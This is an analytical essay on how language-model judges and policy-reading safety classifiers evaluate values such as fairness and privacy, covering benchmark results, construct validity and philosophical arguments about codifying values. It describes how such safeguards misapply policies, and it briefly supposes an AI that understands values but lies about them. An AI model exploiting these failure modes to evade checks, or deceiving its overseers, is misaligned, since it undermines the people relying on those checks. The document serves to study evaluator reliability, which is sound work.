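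The prompt's first paragraph gives the value term and its definition, the second describes the case, and the third contains the instruction to reason and the list of possible verdicts. A separate rule, outside the prompt, combines the verdicts on many members into a verdict on the community. An engineer might call the community fair if nine members in ten pass, or only if all of them do. Under the stricter rule, wrongly failing one member makes the whole community fail.

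Yao, Yi and Xie (2024), in *CLAVE*, write a judge of chatbot answers as a function:

d = E( T(I, v, s, r) )

The template T joins the instruction I, the definition v, the scenario s and the response r into one prompt. The model E takes this prompt and returns d, one of a few permitted labels, such as "adheres to", "opposes" or "unrelated". Like a hand-written property, this procedure takes a case and returns a verdict, but E is learned rather than written by hand.

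The corrected test of give and take divides Ana's two offers by her six requests and gets 0.33. Her broken wrist doesn't affect the result because the log doesn't record injuries. The judge's verdict can depend on the injury and on how the model interprets "about as much". It can also depend on the case description, which mentioned the injury but might have left out that all six requests came before it. Reordering the sentences or updating the model may change the verdict too. If the mothers would excuse an injured member, a verdict that excuses Ana is closer to what they mean than the ratio is. Otherwise, the verdict adds an exception that the definition does not contain.

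According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the request for reasoning is meant to make the model compare the case with the definition before it answers. The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the verdict. In that work, a language model also drafts the definition, in at most ten words, from a political science paper that uses the concept, so a person may have written neither the evaluator nor the definition it applies.

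### From training signal to general-purpose judge

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. They gave a language model a list of plain-language principles and had it use them to criticise and rewrite its own answers. Then they showed a model a principle and two answers to the same request, and asked which answer was better. Those choices replaced human labels for harmlessness in training the next model. Here a model applied the written rules to cases directly, whereas the later constitutional classifiers used written rules to generate training cases.

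In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues popularised the term "LLM-as-a-judge" with MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions for chatbots. They asked GPT-4 which of two chatbots had answered better, and it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They also described biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position in the prompt. The study gave engineers a reason to try judges on other questions, but it concerned the general quality of answers, so it doesn't show that a judge recognises fairness.

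### Three sources of meaning

A judge can get the meaning of a value term from what it learned about the word in training, from a definition in the prompt, or from worked cases in the prompt. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) builds a toxicity prompt in four versions, each adding to the last. The first contains only the question of whether a comment is toxic. The second adds definitions of categories such as insults and threats, the third adds five levels from very toxic to very healthy, and the fourth adds three example comments, each with the percentage of people who found it toxic.

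Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge, relied on the first source alone when he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that the question assumes that there is a single correct answer and that the model can supply it. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) disputes the second assumption, arguing that pre-training on huge amounts of text does not equip a model to report ordinary meaning. For value terms, the first assumption is more doubtful. For example, both of uHelp's communities used "fair" in an ordinary way but would have disagreed about the same member.

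The three sources usually point to the same verdict, so a judge may match human labels without using the definition. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this argument about codebooks, the written instructions that social scientists give to people who label texts. To find out which source the judge follows, a tester has to make them conflict. For example, the definition could say that "fair" means tasks are spread evenly among the volunteers, and the case could describe a group whose volunteers share the work evenly but where one member only asks for help and never volunteers. If the judge calls the group unfair because of her, it has followed the ordinary meaning of the word instead of the definition.

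Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, created such conflicts in three collections of political texts. They kept the codebook's definitions but attached each to a different label, so that "rally" might carry the definition of a march. They reassigned the definitions in ten different ways, and each time had Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, label 1,000 documents from each collection.

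| Texts | Answer fits the original label | Answer fits the reassigned definition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 55.8% | 10.8% | 33.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 20.9% | 12.9% | 66.2% |
| Party manifestos | 30.3% | 3.2% | 66.5% |

The model seldom followed the shuffled definitions, but they evidently changed its answers, mostly to labels that neither scheme supports. On the reports of violence, it had scored about 0.55 with the original codebook on weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. F1 and the percentages in the table are different measures, but the drop from about 0.55 to 21% is too large for that difference to explain.

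A larger model did not reliably do better. In a smaller test with 200 documents and one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B followed the reassigned definitions in 24.5% of cases for both protests and violence, and never for the manifestos. The smaller Llama-3-8B followed them in 28.0% of cases for protests, 18.0% for violence and 7.0% for the manifestos. Both models still followed the original labels more often than the reassigned definitions in all three collections. Training on human-labelled texts made the models follow the original labels more often in all six combinations of model and collection, by 5 to 29 percentage points. It reliably made them follow the supplied definitions more often in only one combination, by two points. These are older open-weight models, and newer ones might follow a definition more closely.

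Labelled examples had much more influence than definitions. Mishra and colleagues gave every definition a new label and put similar, already labelled texts into the prompt. When those texts kept their old labels, Mistral's F1 under the new scheme was between 0.02 and 0.03. When they relabelled the texts to match the new definitions, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70. If a community rewrites its definition of fairness but leaves the old examples in the prompt, the model will therefore probably keep judging cases by the old definition.

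A person told to use the definition of a march for the word "rally" might take the instruction for a printing error. As Mishra and colleagues say, the test covers reassigning definitions to different labels, not changing a category's boundaries, which is what people who argue about a value term usually want to do. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) is better suited to testing this. It swaps one competing definition for another, for concepts that include hate speech, and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. It also measures how much the labels change when a definition is only paraphrased, because if a swap changes them no more than a paraphrase does, the change may not come from the meaning.

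Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on toxicity, which datasets define differently. A hate-speech definition requires an attack on somebody's identity, whereas one from online gaming covers any disruptive behaviour. When the researchers supplied a definition from another dataset, the models' verdicts shifted systematically. The confidence that the models stated, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not fall, so it could not be used to detect that the definition was the wrong one for the data.

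Supplying the right definition was less effective at fixing mistakes. The researchers first asked the models to classify comments using only the name of the task, then added the correct definition, examples or an automatically refined prompt. These additions fixed only 34.8% of the original errors, and those made with high confidence were the hardest to fix. An "error" here means disagreement with the dataset's label, and some labels are presumably wrong, so the share of real mistakes that prompting can fix may be higher.

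Casanova and colleagues also asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Within a given dataset, models with more similar explanations tended to classify better. The partial correlation was 0.41, which corresponds to about 17% of the variation in performance that remains after controlling for the dataset. That is enough to help in choosing between models. Together with the shuffled-codebook results, it suggests that a definition adjusts the concept a model already has but rarely replaces it.

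Some of what human raters mean may be in none of the three sources. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judges with people who graded essays and chatbot answers. The judges matched the graders most closely where a rubric pointed to something visible in the text. They matched less closely, and all missed in the same direction, where a grade depended on outside knowledge, such as how other learners of English write. The judges may have read the rubric literally, but the paper's data can't separate this explanation from the others it considers. The same problem could easily arise with values. For example, the single mothers might all feel that minding a child for a night counts for more than lending a chair, even though nobody has written it down.

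### Safeguards that read a policy at run time

Llama Guard and similar classifiers learn a fixed list of hazards. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model in two sizes that takes a policy written by the developer and the content to check. *PAM* (2025) describes such models as returning a decision and the reasoning behind it. NVIDIA has a smaller model of the same type. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses gpt-oss-safeguard to stop programmers from sending confidential data to a coding assistant. The safeguard reads its policy from a text file before it checks each request, and editing that file is the only way to configure the safeguard.

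A model can be trained to rely on whatever policy it receives. *GSPR* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 19 lists of hazards with 167 policies in total. Each training prompt contained a selection from one list, always including the policy that applied, so the model could not succeed by memorising one list. The model earned part of its reward for a correct "safe" or "unsafe" verdict and part for naming the correct category.

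In tests by Li and colleagues, the general model GPT-5.6-terra correctly sorted 90.6% of the requests in one dataset into safe and unsafe, but its accuracy on the category was only 46.3%. A developer who looked only at the first figure would think the model was applying the policy, even though many of its correct verdicts came with the wrong category.

According to *LPG* (2026), a policy-reading safeguard has to find the relevant clauses in what may be a long document and base its verdict on them. The benchmark *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tests this by pairing each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot with three policies and asking models to list every rule the conversation broke.

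At the first level, each rule is independent of the others. In one conversation about privacy, the chatbot breaks a rule by advising on the use of a named person's social-media posts without adding that this is not legal advice. More than half of the rules at this level are distractors, which concern the same topic but do not apply. One distractor forbids recommending that somebody's exact whereabouts be published. The conversation touches on location data, but the chatbot never makes that recommendation.

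The second level adds rules that depend on others. An exception can waive a rule, and a condition can make one stricter. In the same example, an editor's deadline excuses the missing disclaimer but adds a duty to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers have cleared it. The third level keeps this structure but rewrites the policy in invented concepts defined only in the prompt, so that a model cannot rely on familiar ideas about safety. The average policy has 16 rules at the first level, 29 at the second and 33 at the third.

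| Model | Single rules | Dependent rules | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which a model's list of broken rules was exactly right, so a single error makes a list wrong, even in a long policy. Zhang and colleagues also report a disagreement rate, which is the number of rules wrongly added or missed divided by the number of rules on either the model's list or the correct one. For GPT-5.5 it was 10.3%, 15.3% and 30.8% at the three levels. Combined with the average number of rules, these rates imply that GPT-5.5 misjudged between 3% and 4% of rules at each of the first two levels, and between 6% and 9% at the third. The fall in its score from 54.0%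 to 35.3% between the first two levels therefore comes mostly from the longer policies, while the further fall at the third level reflects a loss of accuracy on individual rules.

By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B makes errors earlier, misjudging 6% to 8% of rules at the first level and at least 11% at the second. When the researchers organised the relevant context and asked about one rule at a time, its exact matches at the second level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. It could apply most rules, including their exceptions, when it did not have to work out by itself how the whole policy fitted together.

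The distractors mattered little. At the first level, rules that did apply caused most of the errors, often more than 90%. Models matched a keyword without checking who had said it, so GPT-5.5 could mistake a claim that the chatbot had quoted or denied for one it endorsed.

The reference answers also come from language models. Three models voted on each rule, and experts who reviewed a random sample agreed with over 90% of the results. Exact matching is sensitive to mistakes in these answers. If 1% of them were wrong, about 15% of the cases at the first level and 28% at the third would contain a mistake, and a perfect judge would be marked wrong on those cases.

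Another approach combines the rules outside the model. In *PL-Guard* (2026), a language model decides only whether certain predicates hold, and a hand-written logic program derives the verdict from them. *ShieldAgent* (2025) uses a model to break an organisation's handbook into policies, each with its definitions, scope and source, and then into rules built from predicates. Exceptions become lines that a person can read. But the rules can still contain the value term. One predicate in PL-Guard's smallest policy is "request_is_harmful", and its description says that the request asks for "actionable harmful, illegal, abusive, or dangerous instructions". This resembles Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy in having a readable structure above, but at the bottom it has a model's reading of "harmful" instead of a checkable property.

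### Judging what agents do

An agent's values show in its actions, so a judge of agents has to read a record of events. MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Alexander Pan and colleagues, was an early step toward such a judge. Like Jiminy Cricket, it consists of text adventure games, but a language model did most of the labeling, marking which scenes involved deception, harm or the pursuit of power. Pan and colleagues used these labels to score the agents that played the games.

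Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, built 394 simulated software environments and 4,335 tasks, each of which sets two values against each other without naming them. Language models generated the material, and psychologists checked and repaired every item. Each task comes with two model records of behaviour, one favouring each value, and with a rubric derived from them. A rubric item asks a question about the agent's behaviour and describes what would earn 0, 1 or 2 points. The judge reads the whole record of what the agent did and scores every item, and the benchmark then computes

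adherence to a value = R × (sum of weight × points) ÷ (2 × sum of weights)

where R only sets the scale. If a value has one item with weight 2 that earns 2 points and another with weight 1 that earns none, its adherence is R × 4 ÷ 6, or two thirds of the maximum. The two values have separate items, so an agent can score high on both. A Bradley-Terry model then ranks the values by how often each outscores its rival.

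This divides the judge's work into small questions about observable behaviour, and people can still inspect the weights and the sum. Dong and colleagues found that 14 models behaved much alike, with average adherence to a set of five moral values ranging only from 5.94 to 6.27. The models may share a profile, but a judge that gives middling scores to most behaviour would also produce a narrow range. The agreement in rankings is harder to explain that way. For example, privacy came last or second to last for all 14 models on one list of everyday values.

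In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) examine the advice chatbots give. Their ValueJudge uses one model to detect which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security or achievement, are present in a text. A second model then labels the text's stance on each of those values as encouraging, discouraging or neutral.

Two human annotators agreed on detection with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, and on stance, with "absent" as a fourth label, at 0.81. The judge agreed with human annotators at about 0.62 on 240 examples. Rakshit and colleagues report this figure for the "two-stage setup" without specifying detection or stance, so it may not measure the same step as the 0.75. If it describes the final labels, the human figure to compare it with is 0.81, and the judge falls short by about 0.19 instead of 0.13.

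The higher human figure for stance does not mean that stance is easier. Two people who disagree about whether a value is present also disagree on the four-label version, so their raw agreement on the same texts can't be higher with four labels than with two. Kappa can still be higher, because chance agreement is usually lower with four labels.

Rakshit and colleagues use the judge to compare the values in a model's advice with those in its statements about what it would encourage. GPT-4o's consistency score was 0.451 when it answered at once and 0.422 when it reasoned first. Their statistical test suggests that the choice of scenarios is unlikely to have produced the difference. The test can't rule out that the judge interprets the two kinds of answer differently, which matters because the effect is small and the judge's agreement with people is moderate.

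Other evaluators do not start from a fixed list of definitions. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents household robots with scenes such as a wet floor next to a crying woman. A language model first writes how each person affected by an action might react to it, and a model then extracts the value the action serves from those reactions. The extracted values can be as specific as "gentle deference to support elderly independence". The reactions are simulated, though, so they reflect a model's predictions of what an elderly resident would care about.

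Other judges then filter the scenes and labels with yes-or-no questions. Han and colleagues first tried a five-point scale, but the judge gave a 4 or 5 in more than 85% of cases. The filters match the researchers' own verdicts well, with average F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.98. However, these scores count "pass" as the positive answer, so a lenient judge can score highly. If nine in ten cases should pass, a judge that passes everything scores 0.95.

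They also told the robots' models which value to put first. When that value conflicted with a model's usual preference, the model picked the wrong action 80% of the time on average. Some of the errors came from failing to match actions to the named value, and some from failing to choose against the usual preference. These models were choosing actions rather than issuing verdicts, but, as with toxicity, an instruction in the prompt often failed to override what the models had learned in training.

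CLAVE combines a judge with a small classifier. A large language model extracts general concepts from a response, such as "advocating for personal choice". A smaller model, trained on fewer than 100 human-labelled examples per value, decides from those concepts whether the response serves the value. Yao and colleagues chose this design because large prompted models did poorly on an unfamiliar value system, while small trained ones were not robust to rewording. The small model never receives the original response, so it cannot recover anything the large one missed.

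### How far the shift has gone

Language-model judges and policy-reading safeguards are now common in research on language models and the agents built from them. The formal works on multiagent systems discussed here, including those from 2026, don't use language models to judge cases. Osman and d'Inverno, Montes and Sierra, and the study of water distribution use hand-written properties, while the studies of Swiss travellers and simulated firefighters learn scores from comparisons. These few works were chosen because they address grounding, so they can't establish how common judges are in the field as a whole.

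*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ValuePlanner, a system that falls between the two groups and controls a simulated household agent. Its states are explicit lists of facts, such as which table an apple is on, and its objective adds up weighted gains in seven values over every step, much as Sierra and colleagues added up preferences along a path. But a language model proposes the goals, and another call to a model criticises how well they would serve the values. A conventional planner then works out the actions and rejects goals that the agent cannot reach. Zhang and colleagues require that the gains for the same sequence of actions always receive the same score, which a hand-written formula guarantees but a language model may not.

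The choice between a language-model judge and a formula depends partly on the material. A conversation or an agent's record is already text, and nobody has a short formula for whether it respects privacy. A simulated economy consists of numbers, and the program may need to evaluate a great many states. Sierra and colleagues compared tax rules using 20,000 games of ten rounds. Scoring every round with a judge would take 200,000 calls, while equality can be calculated with a line of arithmetic.

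## What it means for an evaluator to be faithful to a value

Cost is a reason to prefer a formula to a judge, but a learned evaluator may follow the value more closely than a hand-written property could. "Follow" has at least five meanings here, and an evaluator can do well by one and badly by another.

| Sense of faithfulness | What a tester looks for |
|---|---|
| Agreement on ordinary cases | The verdicts match the reference standard on cases like those in training |
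| Agreement on new kinds of case | The verdicts still match in settings unlike those in training |
| Stability | The verdict stays the same when only irrelevant facts change |
| Responsiveness | The verdict changes when relevant facts change |
| Discrimination | The evaluator tells the value apart from similar ones, such as privacy from anonymity |

Accuracy on held-out test cases usually measures only agreement on ordinary cases.

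### Two privacy evaluators with equal accuracy

Suppose a company wants to catch privacy violations in messages that an automated assistant sends to its staff. Its raters call a message a violation if it shares someone's personal information without their consent. They label 200 test messages, half of them violations. Of the 100 violations, 95 contain a name, compared with only 5 of the 100 harmless messages, most of which are about deliveries and meeting rooms.

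Two trained evaluators are tested on 100 violations and 100 harmless messages. One flags every message that contains a name, so it catches 95 of the violations and wrongly flags 5 harmless messages. The other flags messages that share personal information without consent, but it misjudges 5 messages in each half because short messages often leave consent unclear. Both have an accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of 95%. If the consent evaluator's mistakes are unrelated to whether a message contains a name, the two agree on about 181 of the 200 messages.

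A village clinic then uses both evaluators to check its newsletter, giving them each item with the staff's notes on it. One item says that the village dentist is back at work after treatment for alcoholism, and the notes say he asked the staff to tell nobody. The village has only one dentist, so every reader will know who he is. The names evaluator passes the item and the consent evaluator flags it. Another item says that Maria Lopez's operation went well, and the notes say she asked the clinic to announce it. The names evaluator flags this item and the consent evaluator passes it.

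The names evaluator is wrong when an item names somebody with consent, or lacks consent but names nobody. If d is the share of such items, the evaluator's accuracy is 1 − d. In the office, d was 0.05. If half of the clinic's items resemble the two above, d is 0.5 and accuracy falls to 50%. The consent evaluator stays at 95%, provided it classifies the clinic's notes as accurately as it did the office messages. Nobody could have worked out the clinic's d from the office test scores.

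A stability test can easily miss an evaluator's flaws. Replacing "Maria Lopez" with "Ana Silva" changes neither evaluator's verdict. But if the tester replaces her name with "our receptionist", and the clinic has only one, the names evaluator stops flagging the item even though every reader still knows who had the operation. The tester has to know that this change is irrelevant to privacy here, though it would matter in a hospital with forty receptionists. Designing the test therefore takes some understanding of privacy. Stability also means little by itself, since an evaluator that flags everything is perfectly stable.

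The tester can check responsiveness by changing the note about Maria Lopez from "asked us to tell everyone" to "asked us to tell no one". The raters' verdict reverses, and so should the consent evaluator's. The names evaluator flags both versions. Because the two versions differ by only a couple of words, a change of verdict can't be due to topic, length or style.

The names evaluator fails the test of discrimination because it reports a lack of anonymity as a violation of privacy. The consent evaluator may also fail. If it flags a message saying that Tom borrowed a colleague's bicycle without asking, it has confused privacy with permission in general. It would also flag a message about a nurse who gives an unconscious patient's allergy record to an ambulance crew, which few people would call a violation of privacy. In that case the evaluator follows the raters' rule exactly, but the rule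 is too simple. The office messages contained no emergencies, so the raters never had to consider one.

For some purposes, the evaluator that searches for names is the better starting point. A statistics office that publishes survey answers may use "privacy" to mean that nobody can identify the people who gave them. Searching for names is then a sensible but incomplete check, while asking about consent tests for something else. How well an evaluator follows a meaning is a separate question from whose meaning should count.

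### Construct validity

Social scientists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because nobody can observe intelligence or social status directly. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought social scientists' measurement methods to the study of computer systems. They call the abstract quality being measured a construct and the procedure that produces a number for it an operationalization. Privacy is a construct, and each of the two evaluators operationalizes it. Construct validity is the extent to which an instrument measures the construct it is named for, and they stress that it is always a matter of degree.

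"Measurement and Fairness" divides construct validity into seven aspects, four of which concern what the measurements mean. Face validity is whether the measurements look plausible. Content validity is whether the procedure covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. Convergent validity is whether the results correlate with those of other, already validated measures. Discriminant validity is whether the results correlate with measures of other constructs only as far as the constructs themselves are related. This corresponds to telling a value apart from similar ones. The other three aspects concern use: whether the measurements predict related facts, whether they support known hypotheses, and what follows from relying on them.

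Their clearest example of a failure of discriminant validity comes from American health care. Hospitals use models to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care, assuming that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. Many of these models use the predicted cost of a patient's future care as a measure of need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one model picked were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. Because Black patients had less access to care, they had cost less than white patients with comparable needs. Such a model could predict costs perfectly on new patients and still be a poor measure of need, just as the names evaluator could detect every name and still be a poor measure of privacy.

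Jacobs and Wallach also warn against being reassured when instruments agree. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other programs that use arrests, and all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest and count arrests of innocent people. Language-model judges could easily share errors in this way. If several models have learned from similar texts to associate names with privacy complaints, their agreement about what violates privacy is weak evidence that they are right.

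Later researchers applied these ideas to language models. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) uses concepts from psychological testing to examine measures of bias, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the framework of Jacobs and Wallach to language-model judges. It separates random errors from systematic ones. The distinction matters when somebody adds up verdicts. Suppose that 100 newsletter items contain no names, but 20 of them violate privacy by describing a person. A consent evaluator with a random error rate of 5% flags about 23 items, which is close to the true number. The names evaluator flags none, and a larger sample would not correct this error.

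According to Jacobs and Wallach, many disputes about how to measure fairness are really disputes about what fairness is, and researchers should state which understanding they mean to measure. In the case of the two uHelp communities, an evaluator that perfectly follows the single mothers' meaning is measuring a different thing from the older community's meaning, rather than measuring the older community's meaning badly.

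### The argument that learned evaluators are more faithful

A descriptive condition is one that somebody can check without making a value judgement, such as whether a message contains a name. The philosophical case for learned evaluators starts from doubts about such conditions:

1. No list of descriptive conditions that people could manage captures a value term.
2. Competent speakers nonetheless agree about many cases they have never met before.
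3. A model trained on their usage reproduces this skill.
4. So the model follows the value better than a list does.

Philosophers call the opening claim uncodifiability. Furlan (2024) defends it in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, arguing that nobody can finitely or reasonably spell out all the exceptions to moral principles. He directs this argument at medical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress built an influential theory on the four principles that the Barcelona doctors use in Osman's study. Beauchamp and Childress reduce the frequent conflicts between these principles by making them more specific, but if Furlan is right, they can never finish doing so.

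In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give a simple example of how new facts can change a moral verdict. We learn that somebody broke a promise, and judge that the act was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our original judgement. Anyone listing the conditions that make an act wrong would have to foresee each of these reversals and any that further facts would cause.

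John McDowell gave a deeper reason for doubt in 1981. He argued that if we described all the acts that people rightly call cruel without using evaluative words, the descriptions might have nothing in common that would let an outsider, who did not share the concern behind the word, pick out the next cruel act. People who share the concern can pick it out because they see the point of grouping the acts together. Philosophers express this by saying that "cruel" has no descriptive shape.

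Jonathan Dancy reached a similar conclusion from holism about reasons, the view that a fact which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) notes that the fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way.

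Holism is a serious objection to formulas that give every property a fixed weight, such as Osman and d'Inverno's weighted sum. It doesn't rule out formulas in general. Let c be 1 if a patient consented to a disclosure and 0 if not, and let e be 1 in an emergency and 0 otherwise. A rule that counts a disclosure as a violation only if there was neither consent nor an emergency is

violation = (1 − c) × (1 − e) = 1 − c − e + ce

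Consent lowers the result from 1 to 0 in ordinary circumstances, but in an emergency the result is 0 with or without it. The term ce makes the effect of one fact depend on another, and a programmer can write any number of such terms. To show that lists fail, one must also show that the list of necessary terms is endless or too long to manage.

### Must a learnable word follow a pattern?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply to the claim about shape with an argument from learning. A child hears people call a limited number of acts unfair, then applies the word to new acts, and other people agree with most of her judgments. They argue that her success could not be explained if the acts had nothing in common in their descriptions, so some pattern must connect those descriptions, even if no speaker can put it into words.

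Most philosophers on both sides accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way, so a table could in principle list every possible situation with the right verdict on it. But both sides also agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such a table would not be a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would explain nothing. The encyclopedia adds that an argument for principles needs further premises, such as those Jackson, Pettit and Smith try to supply about what it takes to understand a word.

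McDowell can answer that the child learns a concern along with the word, and that new cases resemble the old ones only in light of that concern. On his view, a person without the concern could not track what she is tracking.

Nobody gives a classifier a concern for fairness. It multiplies and adds numbers that stand for pieces of text, then returns a score. If its scores match people's verdicts on new kinds of cases, then some pattern in the text correlates with how people use the word, and a machine can compute that pattern. This seems to be evidence against the most extreme version of McDowell's claim.

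This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the text usually contains judgements as well as descriptions. A message may say that somebody "betrayed" a friend, "bragged" about a salary or "only" offered help twice. The writer has already judged the case, and the classifier can pick up that judgement from the wording. A fairer test would use neutral descriptions, such as uHelp's log of requests and offers, and would include facts whose importance nobody had pointed out.

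Even if a classifier passed that test, it would compute the pattern without stating it. A network's weights are finite in number, so in a sense they are a list of conditions. But they are more like the imaginary table than a principle, because they contain a great deal that is irrelevant to fairness and nobody can read an explanation off them. Uncodifiability therefore remains a problem for engineers, who still can't write the conditions down or maintain them.

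Success also does not show that the classifier has found the right pattern. The names evaluator computed a pattern too, and it agreed with the raters in 95% of cases. Many different functions fit any finite set of labelled cases, and they may disagree on the next one. A child faces the same difficulty, but other people can question her about her reasons and correct her over many years.

### What a list can still do

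The claim about lists is most plausible when it covers every use of a value word. Osman and d'Inverno needed to define fairness only for a mutual-aid app, with perhaps a dozen recorded facts about each member. A word that can't be codified in general can still be codified for one app. This reply has a limit, because new facts arise even in a small community and the log does not record them, as with Ana's broken wrist.

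A list can also be useful without capturing the value. Philosophers distinguish standards, which are principles that explain why acts are right, from guides, which are principles that help people act well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "buy low and sell high", which defines success on the stock market but doesn't help anyone choose a share, with "have a diversified portfolio", which is useful advice but not a definition. Similarly, a 30 km/h limit outside a school does not define safe driving, but drivers can follow it and the police can check it. For a traffic law, this may matter more than matching the concept perfectly.

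The argument also does not apply to definitions that themselves contain value words. Some philosophers who reject descriptive principles accept ones that link one moral concept to another, for example that an act's being just is a reason to do it. A policy for a judge can likewise say that a member acts fairly if she gives about as much help as she takes, "unless she has a good excuse". No program can check that condition against a log, but a language model can at least try, and the policy's writer does not have to list every good excuse.

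### Does a model acquire the speakers' skill?

According to *Moral Particularism*, another entry in the same encyclopedia, a perfect moral judge would need far more than a set of principles and the ability to apply them, and principles are "at best crutches". Particularists can therefore accept that competent people agree on new cases without consulting a list of principles. A test set of clear-cut cases, such as ETHICS, does not show the limits of that agreement.

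The evidence that models reproduce the speakers' skill is good for ordinary cases and mixed for unfamiliar ones. Delphi did well on agreement but failed on stability, because an irrelevant remark could reverse its verdicts. The constitutional classifiers of 2025 made few errors on ordinary conversations and many on graduate-level chemistry questions. In the experiments with simulated firefighters and drivers, the held-back comparisons came from the same agents as the training data, so they barely tested unfamiliar cases. None of these results shows a model extending "fair" or "private" to an unfamiliar setting as reliably as an experienced person would.

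Competent speakers can usually both apply a label and explain why it fits a case and what would have to change for it not to. In *ValueDCG*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested four open-source language models on both abilities. For each of 13 types of value, they showed the models short texts and asked whether each text expressed the value. The share of correct answers is the "know what" score. They then gave the models the correct label and asked them to explain why the text fits it, rewrite the text to express the opposite value, and rebut a rival interpretation. GPT-4o graded each of these responses from 1 to 5, and the rescaled average is the "know why" score.

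The final measure is the absolute difference between the two scores, and a small difference is supposed to mean a more consistent understanding. Zhang and colleagues report that as models became larger, the two scores did not grow at the same rate, and that better training data improved recognition more than explanation. They suggest that models may produce plausible explanations without understanding the value.

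The measure can't support much of this. A model that scores 0.3 on both parts has the same difference, 0, as one that scores 0.9 on both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a small difference may come from two weak abilities. The measure also subtracts a share of correct answers from a rescaled grade, though the two have no common unit. Finally, each model received the correct label before it explained anything, so it may have given a good explanation of a verdict it would not have reached itself.

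The rewriting task is still close to a test of responsiveness. It would become one if researchers gave the rewritten text back to the same model without a label and checked whether its verdict changed. If the model can rewrite a text to express the opposite value but gives both versions the same label, it has relevant knowledge that its verdicts do not reflect.

A different objection applies even to a model that perfectly predicts what people call fair, since that may differ from what is fair. For a long time, many employers and newspapers called it fair to pay a woman less than a man for the same job. A model trained on their words would have labeled this fair and scored very well against a reference standard from the same period.

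Mistakes about facts have the same effect. Suppose the raters who label the clinic's newsletter live in a distant city and don't know that the village has only one dentist. The item about the dentist's treatment doesn't name him, so they mark it as harmless. A model trained on their labels will predict that verdict accurately, even though the raters would withdraw it if they knew he was the only dentist there. In the example of the broken promise, people changed their minds twice as they learned more, so it matters whether a model predicts their first reaction or the judgement they would settle on with all the facts.

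The person who writes a list may have no better access to fairness than a learned evaluator does, since she too learned the word from other people and may share their prejudices. But if she comes to believe that equal work deserves equal pay, she can write that down even though most of the speakers around her disagree. Training a classifier to match those speakers treats every such departure as an error and adjusts the weights to remove it. A judge that reads a written policy falls in between, because somebody can put the unpopular condition in the prompt. However, Mishra and colleagues' results with shuffled codebooks suggest that the model may not follow it.

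A learned evaluator therefore follows the value better than a written list of conditions in some senses of "follow" but not in others. It can take account of facts that no list mentions, which is a large advantage in new cases. A list's verdict doesn't change with facts the list leaves out, and its author can work out beforehand how it will respond to the facts it includes. It typically fails by leaving out a fact that turns out to matter, such as an injury. A learned evaluator may give weight to a fact that doesn't matter, such as a name, and this may not show in its test score.

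### The exchange over Barnett's post

In 2023 the success of GPT-4 prompted an argument about whether values are as hard to specify as some researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had once maintained. MIRI is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. One of these researchers' best-known texts, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), describes a wish to move one's mother away from the centre of a burning building. The wish can come true in ways that leave her injured or dead, because the person making it forgot to mention her health and the many other things they care about.

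Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepts that MIRI never expected AI systems to fail to understand human values. He distinguishes understanding from what MIRI called value identification, the task of supplying a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones. A system that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent, so nobody could use it as such a function. He argues that GPT-4 answers when people ask, and that it tells good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, though he does not claim that it cares about the answers. He expected GPT-4's successors to provide an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as human judgement.

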